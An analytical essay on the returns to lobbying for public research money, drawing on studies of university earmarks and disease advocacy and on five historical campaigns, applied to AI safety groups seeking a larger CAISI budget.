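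De Figueiredo and Silverman matched these earmarks to the lobbying that 2,382 non-profit colleges and universities disclosed from 1997 to 1999. Universities are useful to study here because the law bars them from funding political action committees, so any apparent effect of lobbying is unlikely to come from campaign donations. Those that lobbied spent an average of $125,726 a year and received $1.92 million in earmarks, a naive multiplier of about 15.

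That average combines universities with very different returns. If no member of either appropriations committee represented the university, the return to lobbying was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a senator on the committee, the average return was $11 to $17 per dollar, and with a representative it was $20 to $36. In one version of the model, a university that spent the average amount on lobbying and was typical in other ways could expect $110,000 in earmarks with no member on either committee, $1.6 million with only a senator and $2.9 million with only a representative. Committee members also sent extra money to home universities that hadn't lobbied, but in that version the extra was only about $107,000 from a senator and $147,000 from a representative.

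Reverse causation is a serious problem here. A university that expects an earmark has good reason to hire a lobbyist, so its lobbying would look productive even if the lobbyist did nothing. De Figueiredo and Silverman addressed this with instrumental variables, which affect how much a university lobbies but have no other connection to its earmarks. One was the university's overhead rate, the percentage it adds to federal grants for buildings and administration. A higher rate makes an earmark more valuable and leaves more money for lobbyists, but few legislators would know the rate. The other was the university's lobbying in the previous year.

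The second instrument is weaker because it works only if last year's lobbying has no effect on this year's earmarks. Congressional staff told the researchers that each year starts afresh, but one leading lobbying firm said in its marketing that winning an earmark takes one to two years. Removing this instrument roughly doubled the estimated effects. So the evidence that lobbying worked for well-represented universities is fairly good, but the exact return is uncertain. Across all the models, the estimates ran from $11 to $68 with a senator and from $14 to $77 with a representative.

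Changes in committee membership give some further support. After North Carolina lost its seat on the Senate committee in the 1998 election, its universities lobbied more and their earmarks fell by half. Arizona gained a seat, and its universities' earmarks rose by 41 per cent while their lobbying stayed level. Arkansas does not fit the pattern, because its earmarks rose after its senator retired from the committee.

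The published version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), gives the result as percentages. For a university with a representative on the House committee, 10 per cent more lobbying brought 2.8 per cent more earmark money. With a senator on the Senate committee, it brought 3.5 per cent more. These figures differ from the 2002 working paper's $11 to $36 partly because that range is an average over everything a university spent on lobbying, while the percentages describe the effect of a small increase. But the estimates for a small increase also differ. Applied to the earmarks that the 2002 model predicts, the percentages imply a return of very roughly $6.40 on an extra dollar of lobbying with a representative on the committee and $4.50 with a senator, while the working paper put it at little more than $1.

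### The next dollar

A donor deciding whether to add to a campaign needs the return on the next dollar, which can be far below the average. The first few thousand dollars of lobbying may tell a willing member exactly what the university wants. After that, more spending mostly repeats the message. The 2002 working paper gives both figures for universities that lobbied:

| | Average return per dollar | Return on the next dollar |
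|---|---|---|
| Representative on the House committee | $15.64 | $1.29 |
| Senator on the Senate committee | $11.79 | $1.00 |

The gap between the average return and the return on the next dollar depends on how earmarks are assumed to grow with lobbying. The main models assume logarithmic growth. If L is lobbying and b is the strength of the effect, the average return is b × ln(L) / L and the return on the next dollar is b / L. The average therefore exceeds the next-dollar return by a factor of ln(L), which is about 12 at the amounts these universities spent, regardless of the data. De Figueiredo and Silverman also fitted a curve in which earmarks grow with L raised to the power 0.23, which fitted about equally well but implies a factor of only about 4. A straight line implies no gap and puts the next dollar's return above $10. Returns probably do diminish, since a flattening curve fitted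 the data better, but the estimate of about $1 for the next dollar is much less secure than the estimates of the average return.

If the figure is right, it helps explain the universities' behaviour. A university should keep lobbying until another dollar spent brings in only a dollar, and the well-represented ones that lobbied seem to have stopped near that point. But most universities didn't lobby at all, and the working paper estimates that 49 per cent of institutions spent too little. Many academics may have doubted that earmarks were a legitimate way to fund research, but those doubts evidently weakened, because universities' spending on lobbying rose from $23 million in 1998 to $62 million in 2003, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

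Estimates for local governments show a similar gap. The New York Times calculated that 44 local governments represented by one lobbying firm got back $18.41 for every dollar they spent between 2001 and 2006. *The Returns to Lobbying*, a paper from the University of Kentucky's Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise, estimates that the average local government that lobbied received about $5 in earmarks for each additional dollar it spent. The lower figure allows for reverse causation, since a county may lobby more because it has won before or because it knows its chances are good.

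This study uses house prices as its instrument. American local governments depend on property taxes, so falling prices gave them a reason to seek federal money. Counties where prices were falling increased their lobbying by roughly 700 per cent from 2006 to 2007, while the rest cut theirs. But members of Congress could see the housing crash too. If they sent more earmarks to struggling counties out of sympathy, the method would wrongly attribute some of those earmarks to lobbying.

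The Kentucky paper also estimates how lobbying affects the chance of getting any earmark at all, and finds a much worse return. Another $1,527 of lobbying raised that chance by an amount worth only about $964. The suggested explanation is that a government has to pay for a year or two of building relationships and planning before it sees a return. Consistent with this, only 19 per cent of county areas lobbied at any time between 2001 and 2014, but those that lobbied in one year had an 82 per cent chance of lobbying in the next. A new AI safety group might therefore spend its first grants without influencing any public spending and still be on its way to a good return, which makes early failures hard to interpret.

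### Disease lobbying

Disease charities are a closer comparison to AI safety groups than universities are, because they ask Congress to fund work that mostly other people will do. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best compared federal research money for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 with the number of deaths from each disease, the tax records of its non-profits and their appearances at congressional hearings. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more than others over the period, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*.

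Advocacy may not have caused all of that difference. Following the same diseases for 19 years and accounting for deaths rules out some other explanations, but a scientific breakthrough could still have attracted both donors to the charity and grants to the laboratories.

Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, came closer to showing how the influence works. They tracked 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and looked for "soft earmarks", report language urging the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to support research on a particular disease. An AI safety advocate might seek similar language for NIST or the National Science Foundation.

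To limit reverse causation, Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself in other years, removed changes common to all diseases, and related each year's outcomes to the previous year's lobbying. They also controlled for deaths, scientific publications and earlier NIH grants. More lobbying for a disease was associated with more soft earmarks the following year. In their appendix estimates, doubling the lobbying was associated with about 0.17 more soft earmarks a year, or about one more every six years.

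Soft earmarks were in turn associated with more NIH money, but only through grants for which the agency had invited proposals on a chosen subject. The association was about three and a half times as large for these grants as for projects that scientists had proposed themselves, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once the calculation included soft earmarks, lobbying had no detectable effect of its own. Lobbyists therefore seem to influence the committee's report, which then influences the agency's calls for proposals. In a Wall Street Journal interview that NYU Stern excerpted in 2014, Hegde said that NIH has to consider what the appropriators want because it needs their money.

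NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect at a modest 3 to 15 per cent of new spending on rare diseases. The invited grants that responded to soft earmarks made up less than a third of all NIH grants. Lobbying was also more likely to be accompanied by a change in funding where scientific opportunity was greater, which suggests that some of it gave Congress useful information. An advocate may therefore do better or worse than these averages, depending on whether they bring a good research proposal or a vague request. The method also can't rule out that a discovery that hadn't yet produced many papers raised lobbying, congressional interest and grants together.

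Best's later work, *Budget Battles* (2019), concludes that disease lobbying succeeded most when NIH's budget was growing and rarely became zero-sum. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) had described NIH funding as largely zero-sum, with the biggest losses falling on diseases that mainly affect women or African Americans, such as cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia. Both accounts could be right if those diseases lost part of their share of a growing total without losing many dollars. The journalist Virginia Hughes (2013), in *The disease olympics*, expected the competition to become zero-sum as research budgets shrank. CAISI's subcommittee has to fit its budget lines within a fixed share, so the disease lobbies' results from the years of growth probably overstate what an AI safety campaign could achieve in a tight year.

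### Private earmarks and a public research line

All these studies estimate something like B × Δp / C in the multiplier formula, the money that lobbying added divided by what the lobbying cost. They don't measure the value of the spending. A university's earmark may come at the expense of better research elsewhere, and de Figueiredo and Silverman found that earmarks shifted money from top-ranked institutions to well-represented ones. A return of $20 to the university could therefore be worth little to research as a whole.

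The studies also concern money that Congress was already handing out in many small pieces. In general, attempts to change policy tend to fail. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on around 2000. Policy hadn't changed on about 60 per cent of them by the end of the study, and the balance of resources between the sides only weakly predicted which side won. Defenders of the status quo had the easier task because they only had to block change. A budget line is easier to change than most policies because Congress has to vote on it every year. But negotiators usually start from last year's figure, so an advocate who wants to triple it has to justify the increase.

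AI safety research also lacks the local connection that made university lobbying work. An earmark let a member bring money home and take credit for it. NIST has its headquarters in Maryland, so a Maryland member on the subcommittee has some reason to defend it, but most people who would benefit from better testing of AI systems live elsewhere and will never notice. If safety groups are like universities with no member on either committee, their return could be close to zero. However, unlike a university, which can't choose who represents it, a safety group can work with whichever committee members already care about the subject.

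Having no financial stake may also help. A safety group with no ties to AI companies can tell legislators that it won't profit from the spending it asks for. Politico's report on Horizon shows how quickly critics will dispute such a claim when a group's funder has ties to those companies.

The figure of about $1 for the next dollar of lobbying applies least well to a safety charity. A university pays its lobbyist and keeps the earmark, so it has a reason to keep spending until another dollar of lobbying brings in only another dollar of earmarks. A safety charity keeps none of CAISI's budget, and it may run out of donations long before returns fall that far. If so, its next dollar could move much more than a dollar of public money. This is a reasonable argument for funding small budget campaigns, but it holds only if the campaign has some influence to begin with.

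### More money and more opposition

Universities' returns seem to have flattened even without much organised opposition, whereas AI safety groups have opponents with money. Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Flood*, expects employees of AI companies to put large sums into politics once their firms go public, and he thinks much of it could be wasted or do harm. Because there are few established safety groups, the money would pass through a few visible organisations with similar tactics. Opponents can easily identify such a cluster, raise money against it, and counter it for a fraction of what it spends.

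Leicht's main example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, who supports AI safety laws, and Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Leicht puts the spending in support of Bores at $19 million. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. Leicht also says that congressional leaders now encourage members to take no position on AI. He thinks money helps a group until it has a message that politicians will adopt and has won over a few champions, and adds little after that.

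One primary is weak evidence for this, particularly since nobody knows how Bores would have done without the money on either side. Elections are also an unusually bad case for a donor, because only one candidate can win and each side's spending partly cancels the other's. A request for another $5 million for CAISI, by contrast, needn't provoke anybody. The danger for budget work is indirect, because if members decide that AI is a subject to avoid, fewer will sign a letter to the appropriators, however modest the request.

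People who want the same money can also oppose a budget increase. After AIDS activists won large increases in the 1980s, advocates for other diseases complained that those diseases were getting fewer research dollars per death, and policymakers pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to mortality rates. Despite this reaction, AIDS ended up with more research funding than any other disease. An increase for AI safety testing could prompt similar complaints from other NIST programmes, or from people who think work on bias and fraud deserves the money more.

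Leicht recommends a wider range of groups, with separate funders and different politics. This would make AI safety harder to caricature, but each new group would face the entry costs that the Kentucky paper describes, and he accepts that building a reputation in Washington takes time. The university data are more encouraging, because institutions that had just begun to lobby did well if they had a senator on the committee, perhaps because they could hire a lobbyist who already knew the staff. However, the sample included very few of these institutions.

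A well-funded coalition may also have aims that conflict with getting an agency more money. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a draft bill that would have strengthened and funded CAISI while overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it because it would override those laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but thought it would probably have failed anyway. The groups may have been right that the state laws were worth more than the funding. But a donor who gave to them hoping for a larger CAISI budget would, in this case, have funded opposition to a bill that offered one.

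## Past campaigns that redirected public research budgets

Studies of many lobbying campaigns can estimate an average return, but only histories of single campaigns can show where the money for a particular win came from and whether the winners liked how an agency spent it. Five American campaigns are fairly well documented. Mary Lasker campaigned for cancer research before the National Cancer Act of 1971, AIDS activists for AIDS research in the 1980s, the National Breast Cancer Coalition for breast cancer research in 1992, Eric Drexler for nanotechnology before a federal initiative in 2000, and Guarding Against Pandemics for pandemic prevention in 2021. Congress voted large sums in the first four cases, which is partly why people remember them, so they don't indicate how often such campaigns succeed. The campaigns' costs are hard to establish, because volunteers did much of the work and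 rich supporters paid for much of the rest.

### Mary Lasker and the National Cancer Act

Mary Lasker, a New York socialite, spent decades lobbying for medical research. With her husband Albert, an advertising executive, and her friend Florence Mahoney, she built a coalition of prominent doctors and scientists (Haley 2023, *Angel in Mink*). According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, testimony by one of her allies, the chemotherapy pioneer Sidney Farber, persuaded Congress to direct $3 million to chemotherapy in 1954. Three years later, the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the cancer branch of NIH, was spending almost half its budget on testing chemical compounds. So Lasker's circle had influenced NCI's spending for well over a decade before she called for a "War on Cancer" in the late 1960s.

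In December 1969, Lasker's Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". She paid for them, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. Senator Ralph Yarborough, who chaired the committee responsible for health, also helped her by setting up an expert panel in 1970 that drew up the plan for a new law. When the House moved slowly, Lasker's committee advertised in selected members' districts and asked readers to telephone or wire Congress. In an oral history held by Columbia University, she recalled that this shocked the members because nobody had done it to them before. She had also paid for most of an advertisement that set out the American Cancer Society's position.

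Mary Lasker's total spending on the campaign is unknown, but her family's wealth suggests its possible scale. Her husband Albert left half of an estate of more than $11 million to the couple's foundation, according to the Congressional Record (1994). The ASCO Post's *A Leading Light in Cancer Advances* reports that the National Cancer Act of 1971 provided $1.59 billion for cancer research over three years. If the campaign had cost as much as the whole bequest, roughly $5.5 million, its naive multiplier would still have been almost 290.

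Much of the $1.59 billion would have come anyway. The Act only authorised the money, and Congress appropriated somewhat less. NCI was already receiving about $230 million a year, and in January 1971 President Nixon had asked for another $100 million. At $330 million a year, NCI would have received about $1 billion over three years, so the Act added at most about $600 million. But Nixon made his request a year after the advertisements addressed to him, so Lasker may also deserve some credit for the extra $100 million, which this baseline counts as money that would have come anyway.

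Lasker's allies wanted to take the National Cancer Institute (NCI) out of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH officials said this would damage basic research, and academics feared losing their share of federal grants. Congress left NCI inside NIH but let it send the president its own estimate of what it could usefully spend, known as the bypass budget.

Lasker had promised a cure, but by the end of the 1970s none had appeared, the public had grown more sceptical and her influence was declining, according to The ASCO Post. The longer record is better, as Michigan Public (2021) notes that the government has spent more on cancer than on any other disease and that many cancers are now far less deadly. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the 1971 funding, because people also smoked less, doctors found tumours earlier and companies developed drugs of their own.

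### AIDS research at NIH

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) is the best-known example of patients changing medical research. Michigan Public (2019) credits it with forcing the government and scientists to "fundamentally change the way medical research is conducted". But much of the increase in the research budget came too early for ACT UP to have caused it, based on figures in Treatment Action Group's *AIDS Research at the NIH*, which was written by activists who had left ACT UP to concentrate on research policy.

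| Fiscal year | NIH spending on AIDS | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $64 million | 44% |
| 1986 | $135 million | 111% |
| 1987 | $261 million | 94% |
| 1988 | $473 million | 81% |
| 1989 | $601 million | 27% |
| 1990 | $744 million | 24% |
| 1991 | $800 million | 7.6% |
| 1992 | $841 million | 5.2% |
| 1993 | $873 million | 3.8% |

About three hundred people formed ACT UP in New York in 1987, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Action on AIDS*. Fiscal 1987 had begun the previous October, so the AIDS research budget had already roughly quadrupled in two years when the group formed. It kept growing fast in 1988 and then slowed. The activists held their most famous demonstration at NIH in May 1990, shortly before growth fell below 10 per cent. Anderson explains in *Demonstrating Discontent, May 21, 1990* that the protest was mainly about access to clinical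 trials and a say in how researchers ran them.

Several others could also claim credit for the early growth. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, says in the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* that he asked the NIH director to quadruple AIDS research in a single year. In 1986 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine called for the government to spend $1 billion a year on AIDS research, also a fourfold increase. Mcdonald reported in *AIDS Funding Outlook Hazy* that Lowell Weicker, outgoing chair of the Senate subcommittee that handled most AIDS money, wanted more funding too. Every year from 1982 to 1989, Congress gave much more than the administration had requested, according to Treatment Action Group. Gay organisations had been lobbying since the start of the epidemic, and the rising number of deaths would have pushed spending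 up anyway.

These accounts are compatible, since officials can more easily ask for a large increase when patients and legislators are demanding one. But they can't all describe the decisive cause. ACT UP probably affected the budget less than its reputation suggests, and had more influence on how researchers used the money.

The spending that AIDS money displaced changed over the decade. At first NIH paid for much of its AIDS work by taking money from other research. In fiscal 1983 it spent $21.7 million on AIDS, of which Congress had supplied only about $9 million as new funding, according to the National Academies' *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). Only about 40 per cent of that year's AIDS spending was therefore additional. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Would Get More Money For AIDs Under Heckler Proposal* (1985) reported that the administration proposed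 to give the National Cancer Institute more money for AIDS, most of it taken from construction.

From 1986, Congress earmarked AIDS money in NIH's regular appropriations. NIH's total budget was growing quickly, from $3.6 billion in 1981 to $7.6 billion in 1990. Excluding AIDS money, NIH still had about $6.9 billion in 1990, although inflation offset much of the increase. The National Academies report attributes part of NIH's growth to AIDS, so the share of AIDS money that was new, rather than taken from other research, was probably much higher by then.

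Of the five cases, this one has the strongest evidence that the research did a great deal of good. Combination drug therapy arrived in 1995 and 1996 and had reached nearly seven million people by 2012, according to *TAG at 20* (Harrington, 2012). Harrington, who was one of the activists, claims only that they helped accelerate it. Drug companies developed many of the treatments, and some would have come without the extra public money, but even a small acceleration would have saved many lives.

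### Breast cancer and the US Army

Breast cancer patients copied the AIDS activists. The National Breast Cancer Coalition formed in 1991 under Fran Visco, a Philadelphia lawyer who had had the disease. In its first letter-writing drive, the coalition aimed to send 175,000 letters to Washington, one for each new American case that year, and sent more than 600,000. By August 1992 the coalition had about 160 member organisations, according to a report from that month republished by the Cancer History Project.

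The coalition asked scientists how much more money they could spend well and settled on an extra $300 million a year, which would have brought federal spending on breast cancer research to $433 million. In its bypass budget, NCI estimated that it could use $220 million. The House Appropriations Committee responded by telling NCI to spend $40 million more on breast cancer and to take the money from its existing programmes. Other cancer groups objected. "Whom would you take money from? Childhood leukemia?" a lobbyist for cancer researchers asked The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter.

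The coalition wanted new money, and its lobbyist thought the defence budget was the most likely place to find it. A 1990 rule separated defence and domestic spending, and moving money between them required more than a simple majority in the Senate. Tom Harkin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee for health spending, had repeatedly tried to shift billions of dollars from defence to social programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *Women Warriors* (1995) recounts that, at the coalition's request, he included $210 million for breast cancer in his next attempt. That attempt failed, and Senator Alfonse D'Amato then proposed transferring 1 per cent of the Pentagon's research budget, or $382 million. His proposal lost by a smaller margin.

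Harkin's solution was to leave the $210 million in the defence budget and have the Army run the research. That needed only a simple majority, and the Senate passed it by 89 votes to 4, according to The Cancer Letter's *Conferees Set $1.991 Bil. NCI Budget, Ax Earmark For Breast Cancer* (1992). Some senators abstained at first and switched to yes when they saw how the vote was going, because they did not want to oppose breast cancer research in an election year.

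The $210 million figure for fiscal 1993 is well established, but the Army had already received $25 million for breast cancer the year before, mostly for screening and diagnosis, according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Review of the Department of Defense's Program for Breast Cancer Research* (1997). If funding would have stayed at that level without the campaign, the campaign added $185 million.

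Some of this money might have come without the coalition. Women's health was popular that year, and Physics Today noted that Congress had put more university projects into the defence budget than ever before. But The Cancer Letter's *Army Will Outspend NCI On Breast Cancer In FY93* reported that even the coalition's adversaries thought it had been crucial, which is stronger evidence than the same claim from its supporters. The coalition probably raised the chance of this funding a lot, and by more than campaigning did for any other sum in the five cases.

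Participants still differ about who else deserves credit. The coalition credits Harkin and D'Amato on its website. In an interview with the Cancer History Project, Visco also credits Senator Arlen Specter with helping to win Republican votes. Daniel Inouye chaired the defence subcommittee, not Harkin as Visco remembers, so the coalition needed Inouye's agreement as well. The main lobby for cancer researchers had opposed special treatment for breast cancer at NCI, but it worked with the coalition for the Army money in the final days.

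The coalition paid a Washington lobbying firm, but most of the effort was unpaid. If each letter took ten minutes to write and send, the letters took 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time work. If the labour and lobbying together were worth $5 million, an invented figure, the naive multiplier would be 42, or 37 after subtracting the Army's earlier $25 million.

The Army money came from other defence spending or from unused room under the defence ceiling, so it did not reduce funding for other cancer programmes. But NCI remained under pressure. Although Congress dropped its instruction to NCI, breast cancer spending across NIH rose from $100 million in fiscal 1991 to $229 million in fiscal 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times. NCI's total budget for 1993 was $19 million less than the president had requested, so some of the increase probably came from money for research on other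 cancers. A year later, President Clinton's budget singled out breast cancer for several years of funding while cutting nine of NIH's 17 institutes, and a congressman asked NCI's director, "Why are we doing this?", according to The Cancer Letter.

NCI doesn't seem to have cut its own breast cancer work because the Army was paying for some. By 1995 NCI was spending $308.7 million on breast cancer, compared with $113.9 million on lung cancer, which killed more Americans. NCI might have increased its breast cancer spending faster without the Army programme, but a cut would have been much stronger evidence of crowding out.

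The Army had no system for choosing medical grants, so it asked the Institute of Medicine to design one. Scientists scored each proposal for merit, and a second panel, which included Visco and other patients, chose the most relevant of the best proposals. The first $240 million, covering two years, attracted 2,641 applications and paid for 444 awards. Some went to speculative projects without the early results that NIH usually expected. Harold Varmus, then director of NIH, was sceptical of targeted programmes like this one because he thought many advances against cancer had come from basic research on cells and genes.

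The National Breast Cancer Coalition's *Department of Defense Breast Cancer Research Program (DOD BCRP) Highlights* claims $4.3 billion in appropriations since 1992, more than 7,358 grants and contributions to 25 commercial products. These figures show that the programme lasted and produced research. To show that the campaign was worthwhile, the coalition would also need to compare those results with what NCI or other researchers could have done with the same money. Other groups copied the method, and by fiscal 2024 the Pentagon had 38 medical research programmes with a combined $1.546 billion, according to ACS CAN's *CDMRP at a Glance* (2025).

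### Nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's campaign is the closest of the five to AI safety advocacy, because he was trying to prepare society for a powerful technology that didn't yet exist. In the 1980s he argued that molecular machines would one day build products atom by atom, a process he called molecular manufacturing. In 1986 he helped found the Foresight Institute to discuss the technology and its consequences. The institute was small, and its first conference, in 1989, attracted about 150 people, according to MIT Technology Review.

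Eleven years later President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative worth about $500 million. According to Wikipedia's *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Mihail Roco, a federal science official, had proposed it to the White House in 1999. About $225 million of the $500 million was new money, and the rest continued research that agencies were already funding.

The Foresight Institute says that Drexler's vision helped to launch the National Nanotechnology Initiative. A critic in The New Atlantis calls the usual story, that chemists and materials scientists hijacked a programme Drexler had inspired, "hugely misleading at almost every point". Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" familiar, which may have made it easier to win support for the initiative. But the scientists and officials who secured the money had their own reasons for wanting it, and they might have secured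 it under another name.

The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* argues that Congress clearly meant some of the money for molecular manufacturing, the research Drexler wanted, but that virtually all of it went to "far more mundane nanoscale research". In an open letter to the president, Drexler complained that short-term projects had diverted resources from molecular machines. In 2003, on Nanotechnology Now, he asked ironically whether the initiative was pursuing molecular nanotechnology.

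The risks that Drexler had publicised may have made this worse. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning about dangerous uses of nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute, Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist and the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, feared that such warnings threatened its funding. He later argued publicly that Drexler's machines were impossible. Smalley also had scientific objections, and Foresight is not a neutral source on his motives. But researchers whose budgets depended on public enthusiasm had good reason to distance themselves from Drexler.

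In the multiplier formula, this campaign's relevant share is close to zero. If Drexler deserved credit for a tenth of the $225 million increase, and 1 per cent of the money paid for work he considered important, he would have moved $225,000 a year towards his goal. The rest paid for useful work on materials and devices, and Strange Loop Canon's *A Progress Check* calls the initiative "a seeming success story in govt funding". But a donor who had supported Foresight to advance molecular manufacturing, or to make it safer, would have got very little from the initiative.

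### Pandemic prevention

Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, founded the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics. His brother Sam, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was its main funder and had a fortune of over $26 billion in October 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. The group was therefore unlikely to fail for lack of money.

The campaign also had influential support. The Hill's *Schumer pressed on pandemic preparedness funding in meeting with advocate* reported that the White House had proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2021. The ideas behind the administration's plans predated the campaign, as a bipartisan commission had published a similar programme that January, according to Slow Boring's *We need to try harder to prevent the next pandemic*. So the campaigners were mostly trying to protect money that others had asked for.

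By the summer the Democrats were fitting their priorities into a $3.5 trillion package, and the pandemic money was at risk of falling to as little as $5 billion. Bankman-Fried met Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. *Voters Support Investing in Pandemic Preparedness*, by Bankman-Fried and Winter, reported a poll in favour of the funding. In September the White House cut its request to a first payment of $15 billion, and a House committee approved $16 billion. Guarding Against Pandemics and 24 other organisations then asked the Senate for at least $16 billion, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *25 Stakeholder Groups ask Congress to Support the $16 Billion Funding Level* (2021).

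The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* reported that the next version of the package had $10 billion. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* later counted only $2.7 billion, and the bill never became law. In March 2022 the White House asked for $88.2 billion over five years, which Congress also didn't provide.

During the negotiations, The American Prospect identified the danger to the $30 billion, which some experts hoped could get through because it was less than 1 per cent of the package and nobody had made it controversial. When a bill has a ceiling, a small item without a popular constituency is among the first things negotiators cut. Gabe Bankman-Fried made a similar point in *Prepare for the Next Pandemic Today*: "you can't take a photo-op in front of a pandemic that's never happened".

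The campaign displaced nothing and achieved nothing through this bill, but it may still have been a reasonable bet. If it cost $10 million and made a $10 billion appropriation half a percentage point more likely (the cost and the half point are invented figures), it would have moved an expected $50 million, or five times its cost. But the White House, a House committee and two dozen other groups were asking for the same money, so there is little evidence that the campaign made even that much difference.

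### What the successful campaigns shared

The successful campaigns tended to have an organised constituency, an ally with power over the budget, and money that didn't have to come from rival programmes.

| Campaign | Constituency | Ally | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 1971 | Doctors, the American Cancer Society and worried voters | Yarborough's Senate committee | An increase for NCI that Nixon also supported |
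| AIDS, 1980s | Patients and gay organisations | Weicker's Senate subcommittee | At first other NIH research, later a growing NIH budget |
| Breast cancer, 1992 | Patients in about 160 organisations | Harkin, and later Inouye | The defence budget |
| Nanotechnology, 2000 | Scientists, few of whom shared Drexler's aims | White House officials | A presidential initiative |
| Pandemic prevention, 2021 | Health groups, but no mass membership | The White House and a House committee | A package with a shrinking total |

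The comparison is only suggestive. Guarding Against Pandemics sought about 140 times as much money as the Army received for breast cancer research, so it may have failed more because of the size of its request than because it lacked a constituency. Many patient groups with members and friendly legislators have also won nothing.

AI safety's weakest point is its lack of a public constituency. It has expert supporters and, since 2026, a lot of money, but no group like the patients who lined the corridors of Congress in 1992. Lasker's advertisements show that money can mobilise the public, but most of her readers already feared cancer, and many had watched a relative die of it. Sam Bankman-Fried's money did not create a movement for pandemic prevention, even during a pandemic. People harmed by AI products could become a constituency for AI safety, but they may want compensation or regulation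 more than a bigger testing institute.

AI safety groups have sympathetic legislators, but the earlier campaigns had Yarborough, Weicker and Harkin, who led the relevant committees. A group that wants a larger CAISI budget probably gains more from the support of one subcommittee chair than from that of a dozen members elsewhere.

CAISI also competes with much larger agencies for a fixed share of the budget. The breast cancer coalition faced a similar obstacle and avoided it by seeking money from the defence budget instead. AI safety advocates could try the same, since the Pentagon already buys AI systems and an extra $20 million would be a tiny part of its research spending. But defence officials might spend the money on making military AI more reliable, which could be valuable without reducing the risks that concern the advocates.

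The breast cancer coalition dealt with that danger by staying involved. Visco demanded a say in the spending as soon as the Army had the money, and she and other patients sat on the panel that chose the grants. Drexler had no comparable role in the nanotechnology initiative and could only complain from outside. AI safety groups are better placed than most patient groups to follow Visco's example, because many of their supporters are researchers who could write calls for proposals or review applications. But staying involved is expensive. In its *Legislative Priority #1*, the National Breast Cancer Coalition asks Congress for another $150 million for fiscal 2026, more than thirty years after its first win. To protect a budget line and influence how an agency spent it, an AI safety group would probably need to pay a lobbyist and a technical adviser for as long as the line lasted.

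## Dividing credit when many people asked for the same money

The breast cancer campaigners of 1992 shared credit for their win with several senators. At least as many people have claimed credit for the first appropriation for the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), though it was only $10 million. *AISN #45* (2024), a Center for AI Safety newsletter reviewing the year, reports that the CAIS Action Fund "successfully advocated for $10M in funding for the US AI Safety Institute" by organising a bipartisan letter from members of Congress. If the letter cost $20,000 in staff time (an invented figure), its naive multiplier, which credits it with the whole appropriation, was 500.

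### Who asked and who decided

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023. President Biden had sent Congress his fiscal 2024 budget eight months earlier, so he can't have asked for the institute by name in it, and the institute began without its own budget line.

On 5 January 2024, Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked the appropriators for $10 million to establish it, according to Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). They addressed their letter to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, who led the subcommittee responsible for NIST. Seven weeks later, six House members, three from each party, asked their own appropriators for the same sum, according to Representative Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). The money was in the final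 bill by 7 March, and Biden signed the bill on 9 March, according to Ripon Advance.

The Center for AI Safety doesn't specify which of the two letters its Action Fund organised. The Senate letter had about two months to influence the negotiations, but the House letter had two weeks at most, and the negotiators had probably settled many of their figures by the time it arrived.

The offices of Young and Representative Haley Stevens also used almost identical words to describe what NIST would do with the money, so both probably worked from the same text. If the Action Fund wrote that text, it supports the group's claim. But NIST may have written it, in which case the members of Congress were passing on what the administration already wanted.

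The senators probably needed little persuading. Young, Heinrich and Rounds were the other three members of a working group on AI led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. By 2023 each of the three also had a fellow paid for by the Horizon Institute, so Horizon's donors could claim some credit too. However, Politico's report on the fellows predates the letter and doesn't show that any of them worked on it.

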